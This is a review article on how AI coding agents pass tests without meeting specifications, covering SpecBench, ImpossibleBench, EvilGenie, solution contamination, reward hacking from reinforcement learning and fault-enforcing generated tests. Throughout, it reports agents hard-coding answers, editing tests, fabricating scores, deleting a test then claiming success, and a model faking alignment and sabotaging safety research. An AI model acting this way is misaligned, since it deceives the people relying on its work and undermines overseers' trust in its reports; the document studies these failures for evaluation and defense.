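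Jones had found the same weakness in February, when he tried examples from his book on the C standard. The compiler allowed arithmetic on whole data structures and let a program declare the same variable twice in one place. He suggests that the model learned from published source code, which nearly always compiles and so contains few of the errors that a compiler must catch. Zhao and colleagues instead blame GCC's "torture" tests, one of the suites Carlini's agents worked against. This suite checks that valid programs give correct output, so a compiler can pass it without rejecting any invalid ones. Both explanations could be true, and Jones's remedy would work for either. He points to a freely available set of tests for the 80 clauses in the C standard that set such constraints.

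### The dispute over Claude's C compiler

Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, makes a more serious accusation about this compiler. He writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that it "hard-codes values to satisfy the test suite" and will not generalise. Taken literally, that would make it the same kind of program as Codex's lookup table.

De Moura gives no example, but the claim likely comes from a code review by Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework and the C compiler Clang. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, calls the project a milestone but says that several design choices suggest an effort to pass tests rather than to build general abstractions. For example, he says the compiler does not appear to read system headers, the files in which an operating system declares the types and functions that C programs use, so it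 hard-codes what its tests need. According to documentation in a third party's copy of the project, *claudes c compiler*, the parser starts with a built-in list of type names such as "pid_t", which a program would normally get from a header.

A built-in list of type names is a shortcut, and the compiler could fail on a program that needs a declaration the list lacks. But using such a list is very different from storing the answers to tests, because the compiler still has to translate each program it receives. It also scored over 97% on SpecBench's valid combinations, which nobody had used to build it, and that is hard to reconcile with the claim that it won't generalise. Lattner's criticism is narrower, in that he expects it not to generalise *well* beyond its test suite, and he says the project's list of reported bugs appears to confirm this. The compiler's results on invalid programs also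 support his view.

De Moura concedes that property-based testing would probably catch the hard-coding, but he argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed way of testing, whereas a proof covers every input. A proof does cover every input to which its theorem applies. But a proof that the compiler translates every *valid* C program correctly would still allow it to accept invalid ones, as the torture tests did.

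SpecBench's figure of 14.5 points is also less informative than it looks. Carlini's agents never worked against SpecBench, so its "visible" tests were as new to their compiler as most of the held-out ones. Only the held-out suite overlapped with the compiler's development, because Zhao and colleagues took 150 of its 299 tests from GCC's torture suite, which they say the compiler passes in full. If so, it passed 99 of the other 149 tests, or 66%, which would make the gap 31 points. On valid programs alone there would be almost no gap. Nearly all of the 50 failures must then be among the 61 invalid programs, which means the compiler wrongly accepted about four in five of them. That proportion describes the fault better than any of the gaps, which depend on how many invalid programs the suite includes.

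The two accounts of how the compiler was written also disagree. Carlini describes 100,000 lines of code, written "without active human intervention" and with a 99% pass rate on the torture suite. Zhao and colleagues describe 186,000 lines, written under "continuous human supervision" and entirely against the torture suite, which they say the compiler passes in full. The difference in size may come from the counting method or from later additions, since Carlini planned to let Claude keep working on the code after publication. Shape of Code gives a total of 106,000 lines, but also reports 351 files averaging 531 lines, which makes about 186,000.

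The more important disagreement is about how the compiler work was supervised. Zhao and colleagues use the compiler to argue that even careful human guidance leaves a gap. Carlini says he left the code to the agents and worked mainly on the tests, which went well beyond the torture suite. The case therefore shows what can happen when a person supervises through tests, but it is poor evidence of what closer supervision of the code would have achieved.

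### Working behaviour in the wrong place

Code can also pass every test and still not be what someone asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table for web pages in a different framework. The original table served as the specification. The instructions required a library of reusable parts and explicitly ruled out one large demo.

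A test can only observe this kind of library through an application that uses it, so the 222 tests ran against a demo page. In six runs the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve they could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but could not read the test code. The researchers then inspected four parts of each library, including sorting and column resizing, to see whether the demo used them.

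| | No access to tests (6 runs) | Access to tests (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 in eleven runs, 161 in one |
| Runs in which the demo bypassed at least one of the four library parts | 0 | 7 |

In those seven runs, the agent had put the working code for sorting, resizing or other functions directly into the demo, and the matching part of the library was either missing or unused. To confirm this, the team replaced library functions with ones that do nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing functions were replaced. The same change to a library that its demo used made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Another GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library, although the agent's final message described the library's components as finished.

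Ma and colleagues say that the agents weren't cheating, because the tests measured real behaviour and the agents produced it. The run that scored 161 supports their view that *using* the tests caused the problem. That agent had access to the tests but never ran the suite, and it built a genuine library. The tests also helped a lot, since each run without them left out at least 33 behaviours. One task and 18 runs are too few to show how common the problem is, but the study does show a failure that SpecBench's gap would not detect, because further tests of the same demo would also pass.

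### Choosing among many attempts by test score

The search that selected the lookup table over a genuine compiler is an extreme case of a problem that can arise when developers ask a model for many solutions and keep one that passes the tests. More attempts raise the chance that at least one is right, but if wrong programs also pass, the tests can't distinguish them from the right one.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. Let p be the chance that a single attempt is correct, t the share of correct programs that pass the tests, and f the share of wrong programs that pass. An attempt then passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If someone makes N independent attempts and picks at random among those that pass, the chance of ending up with a correct program is

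(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>)

The first factor is the share of passing programs that are correct, which doesn't depend on the number of attempts, N. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Suppose every correct program passes the tests, and so does one in ten incorrect programs. The table compares an easier task, on which 20% of attempts are correct, with a harder one, on which 2% are.

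| Attempts | Easier task: at least one is correct | Easier task: the chosen one is correct | Harder task: at least one is correct | Harder task: the chosen one is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 18% | 12% |
| 200 | over 99% | 71% | 98% | 17% |

On the harder task, 200 attempts almost certainly include a correct program, but the chosen program is wrong five times out of six. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had shown this limit on benchmarks of short Python functions. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that passes only after many failures deserves less trust than one that passes first time. When the study penalised wrong programs but not extra attempts, the best number of attempts was still often below ten.

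Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Iyengar found that, among wrong programs, those from stronger models were more likely to pass, with rates from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its passing programs are correct. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time, the figure is 97%, even if 31% of its wrong programs pass. A pass is therefore better evidence of correctness when the program comes from the stronger model, although the same tests catch a smaller share of that model's wrong programs. All these models are old, so the rates can't be assumed to apply to current ones.

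In an agent search, unlike in independent attempts, each version builds on an earlier one. If a version with a shortcut gets the top score, later versions inherit the shortcut. In SpecBench, longer searches didn't reliably shrink the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. The choice of search method had no consistent effect either. Codex had its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, which keeps the best-scoring version so far, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

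An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, followed searches of up to 100 steps on 43 tasks of speeding up code for graphics processors. The agent received timings of its code run in isolation, and the researchers then measured whether the code sped up the training of a whole model. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The team counts every speed-up that failed to carry over as reward hacking, which is too broad, since a real improvement to one small component may make no difference to the whole.

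Having the agent review its own history for signs of gaming cut the rate of such failures on the graphics tasks from 78.5% to about 60% in two of the four versions tested, but did not help in the other two. On a second benchmark, one version raised the failure rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Adding more tests

Zhao and colleagues tested whether adding visible tests that combine features would narrow the gap between visible and held-out scores. They first added some of these tests, then added more that were about as difficult as the held-out tests, and left the held-out suite unchanged. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 once the agent could see tests of combinations. It rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

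The SQL result is encouraging, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points and the whole improvement amounts to roughly three tests. Still, the result is what one would expect if the agent could have built a shared design all along but had no reason to. For the compiler, the researchers think the additional tests required conflicting changes to closely connected code, so a change made for one test broke something else. Carlini's agents had the same problem late in their project.

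The tasks where nothing changed may be the most informative. In those tasks, the agent could practise on tests as difficult as the held-out ones, but it still did much worse on the held-out suite. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some of these combinations are simply hard to implement.

### What the gap measures

The name "reward hacking gap" doesn't fit that conclusion well. The paper says at one point that any positive gap "reflects the agent gaming the proxy", but its inspection of the generated programs found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more programs had features that failed to work together or made mistakes in unusual cases. An honest programmer with limited ability would also do better on tests of single features than on tests of combinations, particularly if given a chance to correct mistakes on the single-feature tests.

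One way to separate the two explanations is to give the same agent the same specification without any visible tests. If its held-out score stays the same, the combinations are probably too hard for it. If the score improves, the visible tests were drawing it away from the specification. Ma and colleagues' runs without tests allow this kind of comparison, but SpecBench's agents always had the visible suite.

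A small gap doesn't prove that a program works well either. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and some of AIDE's attempts at the C compiler reached zero this way. The genuine 7,900-line compiler had a gap of only 10 points but failed more than half of the held-out tests. The held-out score is usually more useful than the gap for deciding whether to use a program.

A gap can also arise when the held-out tests require something that the specification never mentions. Dan and colleagues put 141 of the 731 tasks they reviewed in this category. In one, two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". Reference solutions don't protect against this, because they may contain the same unstated choice as the tests. SpecBench's reference programs therefore show that passing both suites is possible, but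 not that the specification requires everything in the held-out suite.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks for a set of programming tasks. The researchers had first blamed the model for all but one of the resulting discrepancies. Most of the defects caused correct work to be rejected, but two allowed incorrect work to pass. One of those two was in a task that asked for a numerical solver, where a minimal program with no real solver could pass. The three strongest models still wrote real solvers. A weak test makes a shortcut possible, but someone has to inspect the code to know whether an agent used it.

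*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) uses separate terms for this distinction. It calls a pass "unearned" if the program did not really solve the task, whatever the reason. Calling it a violation also requires evidence of a specific mechanism, of intent, and of a real or intended effect on the grade. By these definitions, the SQL database's perfect visible score was unearned but not a violation. There is a much stronger case for calling Codex's table a violation, because an agent doesn't run the test programs through GCC and store their outputs by accident. The table is a clear example of *test exploitation*, in which an agent gets tests to pass in a way it knows departs from the specification.

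Most cases are harder to judge, even with a full record of what the agent did. In Luo and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently classified 39 passes as legitimate, unearned or a violation, and they disagreed on eight. Held-out scores may not help much with that judgement. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking, and that adding held-out tests brought only minimal improvement.

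## How often AI agents exploit tests deliberately

When a wrong program passes its tests, the agent may have tried to follow the specification and failed, or it may have knowingly ignored the specification. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated these cases in *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests to contradict the written specification. They told agents to follow the specification and counted how often the agents passed the tests anyway. A correct program fails these tests, so an agent can pass only by departing from its instructions in some way.

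### Tests that contradict the specification

The tasks were 103 hard programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repairs to real software from the SWE-bench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for each task in two ways. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected answer. For example, one puzzle asks how many integers in a range meet certain conditions, and the altered test required 3 for a range where the right answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the correct test and added a copy with a different answer, so that no ordinary function could pass both. The team discarded any SWE-bench task whose altered tests passed with either the original repair or unchanged code. They couldn't check the puzzles in the same way because they had no standard solutions for them.

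Agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, seeing the failures after each attempt. Their instructions were to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, and not to modify the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and OpenAI's o3 49%. Rates were far lower on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

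Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that detected a particular test, or that counted the test's calls and returned a different value on the second one. When the tests in one task required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 returned an object that counted as equal to any string.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld point out that many of these passes involve corrections a developer might have wanted. In one case, an altered test required a copied setting to differ from the original, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement. This broke the rule against editing tests, but it also made the test correct again. The rates therefore measure how often agents disobey an instruction, and only some of those violations result in wrong code.

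The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the puzzles. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions, all of which prohibited editing the tests. With the two loosest, which didn't mention faulty tests, GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles. With the strictest, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Stricter wording had less effect on SWE-bench, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

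Hiding the tests reduced the rate of exploitation almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and prevented agents from editing them, so it helped most with Opus 4.1. Agents could still write special cases for the tests or redefine equality.

Giving agents a permitted way to stop worked better for the OpenAI models. In the main experiment, agents had instructions to stop at a faulty test, but the system kept reporting failures and prompting them to try again. When the researchers let agents end a run by submitting a phrase that requested human help, GPT-5's exploitation rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' exploitation therefore seems to have come from having no accepted way to give up.

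### Exploitation on tasks that agents could solve

Agents can pass ordinary tasks honestly, so researchers need evidence other than a pass to detect exploitation. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld compared three detection methods in EvilGenie. They gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where the agents could edit both the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers then ran held-out tests, checked for changes to the test files, and asked a language model to judge the final code. People reviewed the submissions any of these methods flagged.

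Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The last row of the table gives results for these nine, and the other rows give results for the remaining 145.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded test answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
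| Wrote a partial solution that suited many of the tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted a test file after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Hard-coded answers on ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

A single rate can mislead because it depends on how partial solutions are classified. One common type searches small inputs properly and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. This might be an attempt to fool the tests or the best the agent could do in its ten minutes. The researchers classed it as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Counting it as reward hacking would have raised Claude Code's rate from 2% to 23%.

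Held-out tests wrongly flagged honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and wrongly passed three of Claude Code's partial solutions. Some programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so searching only the programs that passed would have missed them. The check for edited files mostly flagged cleanup that Gemini did after it had finished. In the one case where Gemini really altered the testing script, its solution was correct.

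The model judge did best. On the 145 clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known case. But the comparison of judges included only 12 confirmed positives, and people did not review every submission that passed all the detectors, so an exploit that every detector missed would probably not be counted.

Judges also do worse on larger programs. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the exploits in their puzzles but only 42% to 65% of those in SWE-bench. One judge accepted an agent's claim that it had kept an old setting for "backward compatibility", although the task was to stop relying on that setting.

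### Finding the published answer

Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own coding models, measured a different kind of shortcut in 2026. Many benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent with internet access can find the fix and copy it. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination". The copied fix is usually correct, so the agent isn't tricking the tests, but its score no longer shows that it could have fixed the bug itself.

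Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor used a model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Most found it on the public web, and some found it in the project's history, which the benchmark had left in the agent's folder. Cursor then built a stricter setup that removed the history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

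Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of all tasks by copying a fix it had retrieved, but its score dropped by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve fixes. It must have been able to solve many of those tasks without copying.

The effect on comparisons between models can still be large. The next table shows Cursor's results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at its highest listed reasoning effort.

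| Model | Standard setup | Strict setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the standard setup but by 6 in the strict one, so more than half the apparent improvement disappears.

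Cursor competes with the companies it tested and uses the findings to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench, but it also reported that its own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison may overstate the copying, because blocking the internet also removes legitimate help such as documentation. Looking up an existing fix is also not dishonest in itself, since a developer with a broken program would usually be glad if an agent found one.

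### How training on test results can create the habit

Developers train coding models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If tests provide the score, an exploit that passes them earns the same reward as an honest solution. NIST warns that models will settle on unintended solutions that score highly unless developers design training tasks carefully.

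A simplified calculation shows how quickly training can make exploits more common. Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts at a hard task exploit the tests and always pass, while 10% of its honest attempts pass. Suppose also that after each round of training, each strategy's share of attempts equals its share of the previous round's passes. Exploits then grow from 5% of attempts to 34% after one round, 84% after two and 98% after three. On an easy task, where 90% of honest attempts pass, exploits reach only about 7% after three rounds. Real training also improves the honest attempts, which would slow the growth.

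Zhao and colleagues cite the Countdown-Code experiment, in which cheating in just 1% of a model's training examples led to widespread exploitation once reinforcement learning began.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero, which share the same design and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero through reinforcement learning. On tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up code, V3 took a prohibited or unintended shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. R1-Zero's rate was 12 to 15 percentage points higher in each of the four task groups.

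The types of shortcut also differed. V3's were mainly "leakage", in which an agent uses information that the designers left accessible. OpenAI's o3 did this when it had to find certain entries in a large log and copied them from a file it came across that already listed the answers. R1-Zero more often fabricated results or tampered with the evaluation. In one task, it had to train a machine-learning model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented scores. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

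Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification, usually about efficiency. Written reasoning like this is some of the best available evidence that an exploit is deliberate. The agents knew what they were doing, although they didn't necessarily describe it as cheating.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero differ in all of their later training, so something other than reinforcement learning could explain part of the gap between them. Thaman found that at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also took shortcuts more often. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, whose training also included reinforcement learning, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to produce the habit, which also depends on what earns the reward and what other training the model receives.

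In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when training rewards exploits. They told a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. It pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases on another. Because the researchers had told the model about the exploits, the experiment is better evidence of what follows from learning to cheat than of how often models discover cheating unaided. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reported some of the same spread from cheating to other misbehavior outside Anthropic's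 training process.

Anthropic's remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. This reduced the wider misbehaviour but not the test exploitation, so the original problem remains for anyone who wants correct software. Mowshowitz argues in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that the remedy works because the model no longer associates the exploit with being the kind of system that does wrong. He doubts that it would fully work on a sufficiently advanced AI.

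### Rates in late 2026

All the 2025 models in these studies now have successors, and the best of these successors cheat much less on the newest public test. That test is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures taken directly from the tracker with tracker figures reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

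| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

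The benchmark also covers much more than software tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary to reach its goal. The 0.8% score therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra will hard-code a test answer.

Evidence from real work is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one, an agent failed to convert a test to a new format, removed it, and then said it had converted the tests. In others, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then disabled them anyway.

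In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that a related behaviour, biased reasoning, had declined across its released models, and it suggested that changes to its training environments were responsible. But its pre-release checks had not shown how serious the misalignment was. Anthropic has since added tests that target the problem directly, including a security exercise that an agent cannot complete without breaking the rules.

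Agents may cheat more often when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents may have understood the statement that passing work would be accepted as permission to cheat, so the 33% is probably higher than it would be under stricter instructions. This is less likely to explain the spread, because seeing a cheat also affected later work. On a new problem with no shared history, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

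This is a practical concern for projects like Carlini's compiler, in which many agents build on one another's code.

### Whether stronger models exploit tests more

The studies disagree about whether the problem grows as models improve, largely because they count different things.

| Study | What counts | Pattern among stronger or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the specification | Higher in general, but lower in newer Claude models |
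| Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld | Hard-coding answers or altering tests | No clear trend overall, and lower in newer Claude models |
| Jain | Points lost when the agent cannot look up the fix | Higher in newer Claude models, with no similar rise in GPT models |
| Thaman | Leaked answers, invented results, tampering and similar shortcuts | Varies with the type of training |
| Gray Swan | Cheating or crossing boundaries on ordinary tasks | Lowest in OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models |

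Whether a model looks honest depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Cursor's strict setup, which suggests that it hardly ever needed to look up a fix. Yet MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring in about 80% of its runs on an early set of tasks called MirrorCode. METR counted attempts to exploit the scoring, including elaborate efforts to extract the grading rules from the testing software, while Cursor measured the effect of one shortcut on the score. SpecBench also reports a large gap for this model, but most of the failures behind it are not cheating.

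Capability alone explains little about how often agents exploit tests. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, but Opus took no shortcuts on standard tasks, while o3 took them in 11.8% of cases. Developers' training choices seem a more likely explanation for this difference.

The exploitation rate on a fixed benchmark can also fall because models become able to solve its problems without cheating, so Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld could not rule out that exploitation had moved to harder tasks. Thaman tested this by making the honest solution more difficult while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. The rate rose for all 13 models, including from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increase for Sonnet was too small to be statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across the models was clear.

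Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more exploitation when the original task was easier. Both results make sense if agents compare the effort of exploiting the tests with the effort of doing the task honestly. In ImpossibleBench, no honest solution can pass the tests, and exploiting the tests of a complicated program requires some understanding of it. In Thaman's benchmark, the shortcut stays equally easy as the honest work increases. Simple precautions such as limiting file access and protecting the checking code cut the average exploitation rate in Thaman's benchmark from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss in honest success.

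Cheating by AI agents could become more dangerous even if it does not become more frequent. In 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute monitored models on cybersecurity tasks and counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. According to The Decoder, every leading model it tested tried to cheat, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action before carrying it out. The institute warned that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage when they succeed. Its figures are lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

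## What AI-written tests check

An agent that writes its own tests can pass them without cheating. If it works out the expected results by reading its own code, the tests will pass even where the code is wrong.

Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of €100 or more, but an agent writes the condition as "total > 100" instead of "total ≥ 100". An order of exactly €100 should cost €90, but the program charges €100. A model asked to test this function may notice the boundary, follow the code for a total of 100, and write a test that expects €100. The test looks thorough because careful testers check boundaries. Like the leap-year test that recorded a wrong answer for 1900, it will pass until someone corrects the code.

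Researchers can identify such tests by running each one on both a faulty and a correct version of the same program. The names in the last column come from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026).

| What the test expects | On the faulty program | On the correct program | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A €100 order costs €90 | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
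| A €100 order costs €100 | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| A €200 order costs €180 | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| A €100 order costs €80 | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

Older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop often produce fault-enforcing tests, because they take the program's current behaviour as the expected result. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), which studied 24 Java projects, found that language models also mainly captured what the program did, even though their training on a great deal of human code might let them infer what a developer meant. Their checks did have more potential to detect faults than EvoSuite's.

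Many generators make this worse by keeping only the tests that pass. If a model correctly derived €90 from the shop's rule, its test would fail on the faulty program, and the tool would rewrite or discard the test.

### Tests written from faulty code

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured how much faulty code misleads models that write tests. They asked 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to write tests from the faulty and fixed versions of 318 Java methods in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs with their fixes. One method compares two pieces of text and should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if Java stores the two as different types. The faulty version returned "false" in that case, and a model that had read it wrote a test requiring "false".

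When the models read the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests enforced the bug and 2.98% revealed it. When they read the fixed code, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. The percentages are low because most tests checked behaviour that the bug didn't affect. Among the tests that gave different results on the two versions, more than half enforced the bug if the model had read the faulty code, compared with about one in twenty if it had read the fixed code.

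Models in reasoning mode, which work through a problem before answering, wrote more fault-enforcing tests than the others (4.61% against 2.94%). Models that wrote a larger share of fault-revealing tests from correct code also tended to write a larger share of fault-enforcing tests from faulty code (correlation 0.72), perhaps because both depend on working out exactly what the code does. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently, but better code comprehension alone would not solve the problem.

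Charoosaei and colleagues studied what happens to such tests as a project develops. They took 145 past changes to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults, such as an altered comparison sign, in or near the changed code. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. For each fault, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, and it wrote a test that covered the changed lines.

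| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforced the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passed on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

An ordinary test generator would discard every test that failed on the current code, including every test that reveals the fault. Between 11% and 29% of the remaining tests would enforce the fault. These rates apply only to code with a fault that the existing tests miss, so they don't measure how often generated tests are wrong in everyday use.

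Some of these tests would look odd to anyone who read them. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required the program to raise an error. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call with default options failed. The generated test required that failure, which someone who knew the library would probably question.

The researchers then followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests and their faults through as many as 49 later changes to each project. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end, and nearly all the others no longer did because developers had rewritten the faulty code. This is unsurprising, since neither the fault nor the test changes unless someone edits it. More worryingly, tests written by the projects' developers caught only 36% of these faults in SciPy, 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit. A developer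 who fixes such a fault will see a test fail and have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. An agent told to keep all tests passing might undo the fix.

### Keeping the code out of sight

A fault-enforcing test copies its expected result from the code, so having the model write tests at a different stage, or changing what it can see while writing them, may help prevent this.

| Order of work | Where the expected results come from | What can go wrong |
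|---|---|---|
| Tests after the code | Mostly the code, even if the requirement is also available | The tests copy errors in the code |
| Tests before the code, by the same agent | The requirement, and whatever the agent already plans to write | The agent writes code to fit a wrong test, or edits the test later |
| Tests from the requirement, in a session that never sees the code | The requirement | The model misreads the requirement, or the requirement leaves something out |

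*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compares tests written after the code with tests written in a separate session. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each task in three collections of Python exercises. For each task, the researchers kept the wrong solution that failed the fewest reference tests, so the remaining faults were hard to find. In one condition, they put this solution into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, then asked the model for tests. In the other, a new session of the same model wrote tests from the task description alone.

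Tests written from the description alone found about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the code found about 14%. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini. In a further comparison, models that saw both the code and the description did only about 2 points better than models that saw just the code. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't close the gap.

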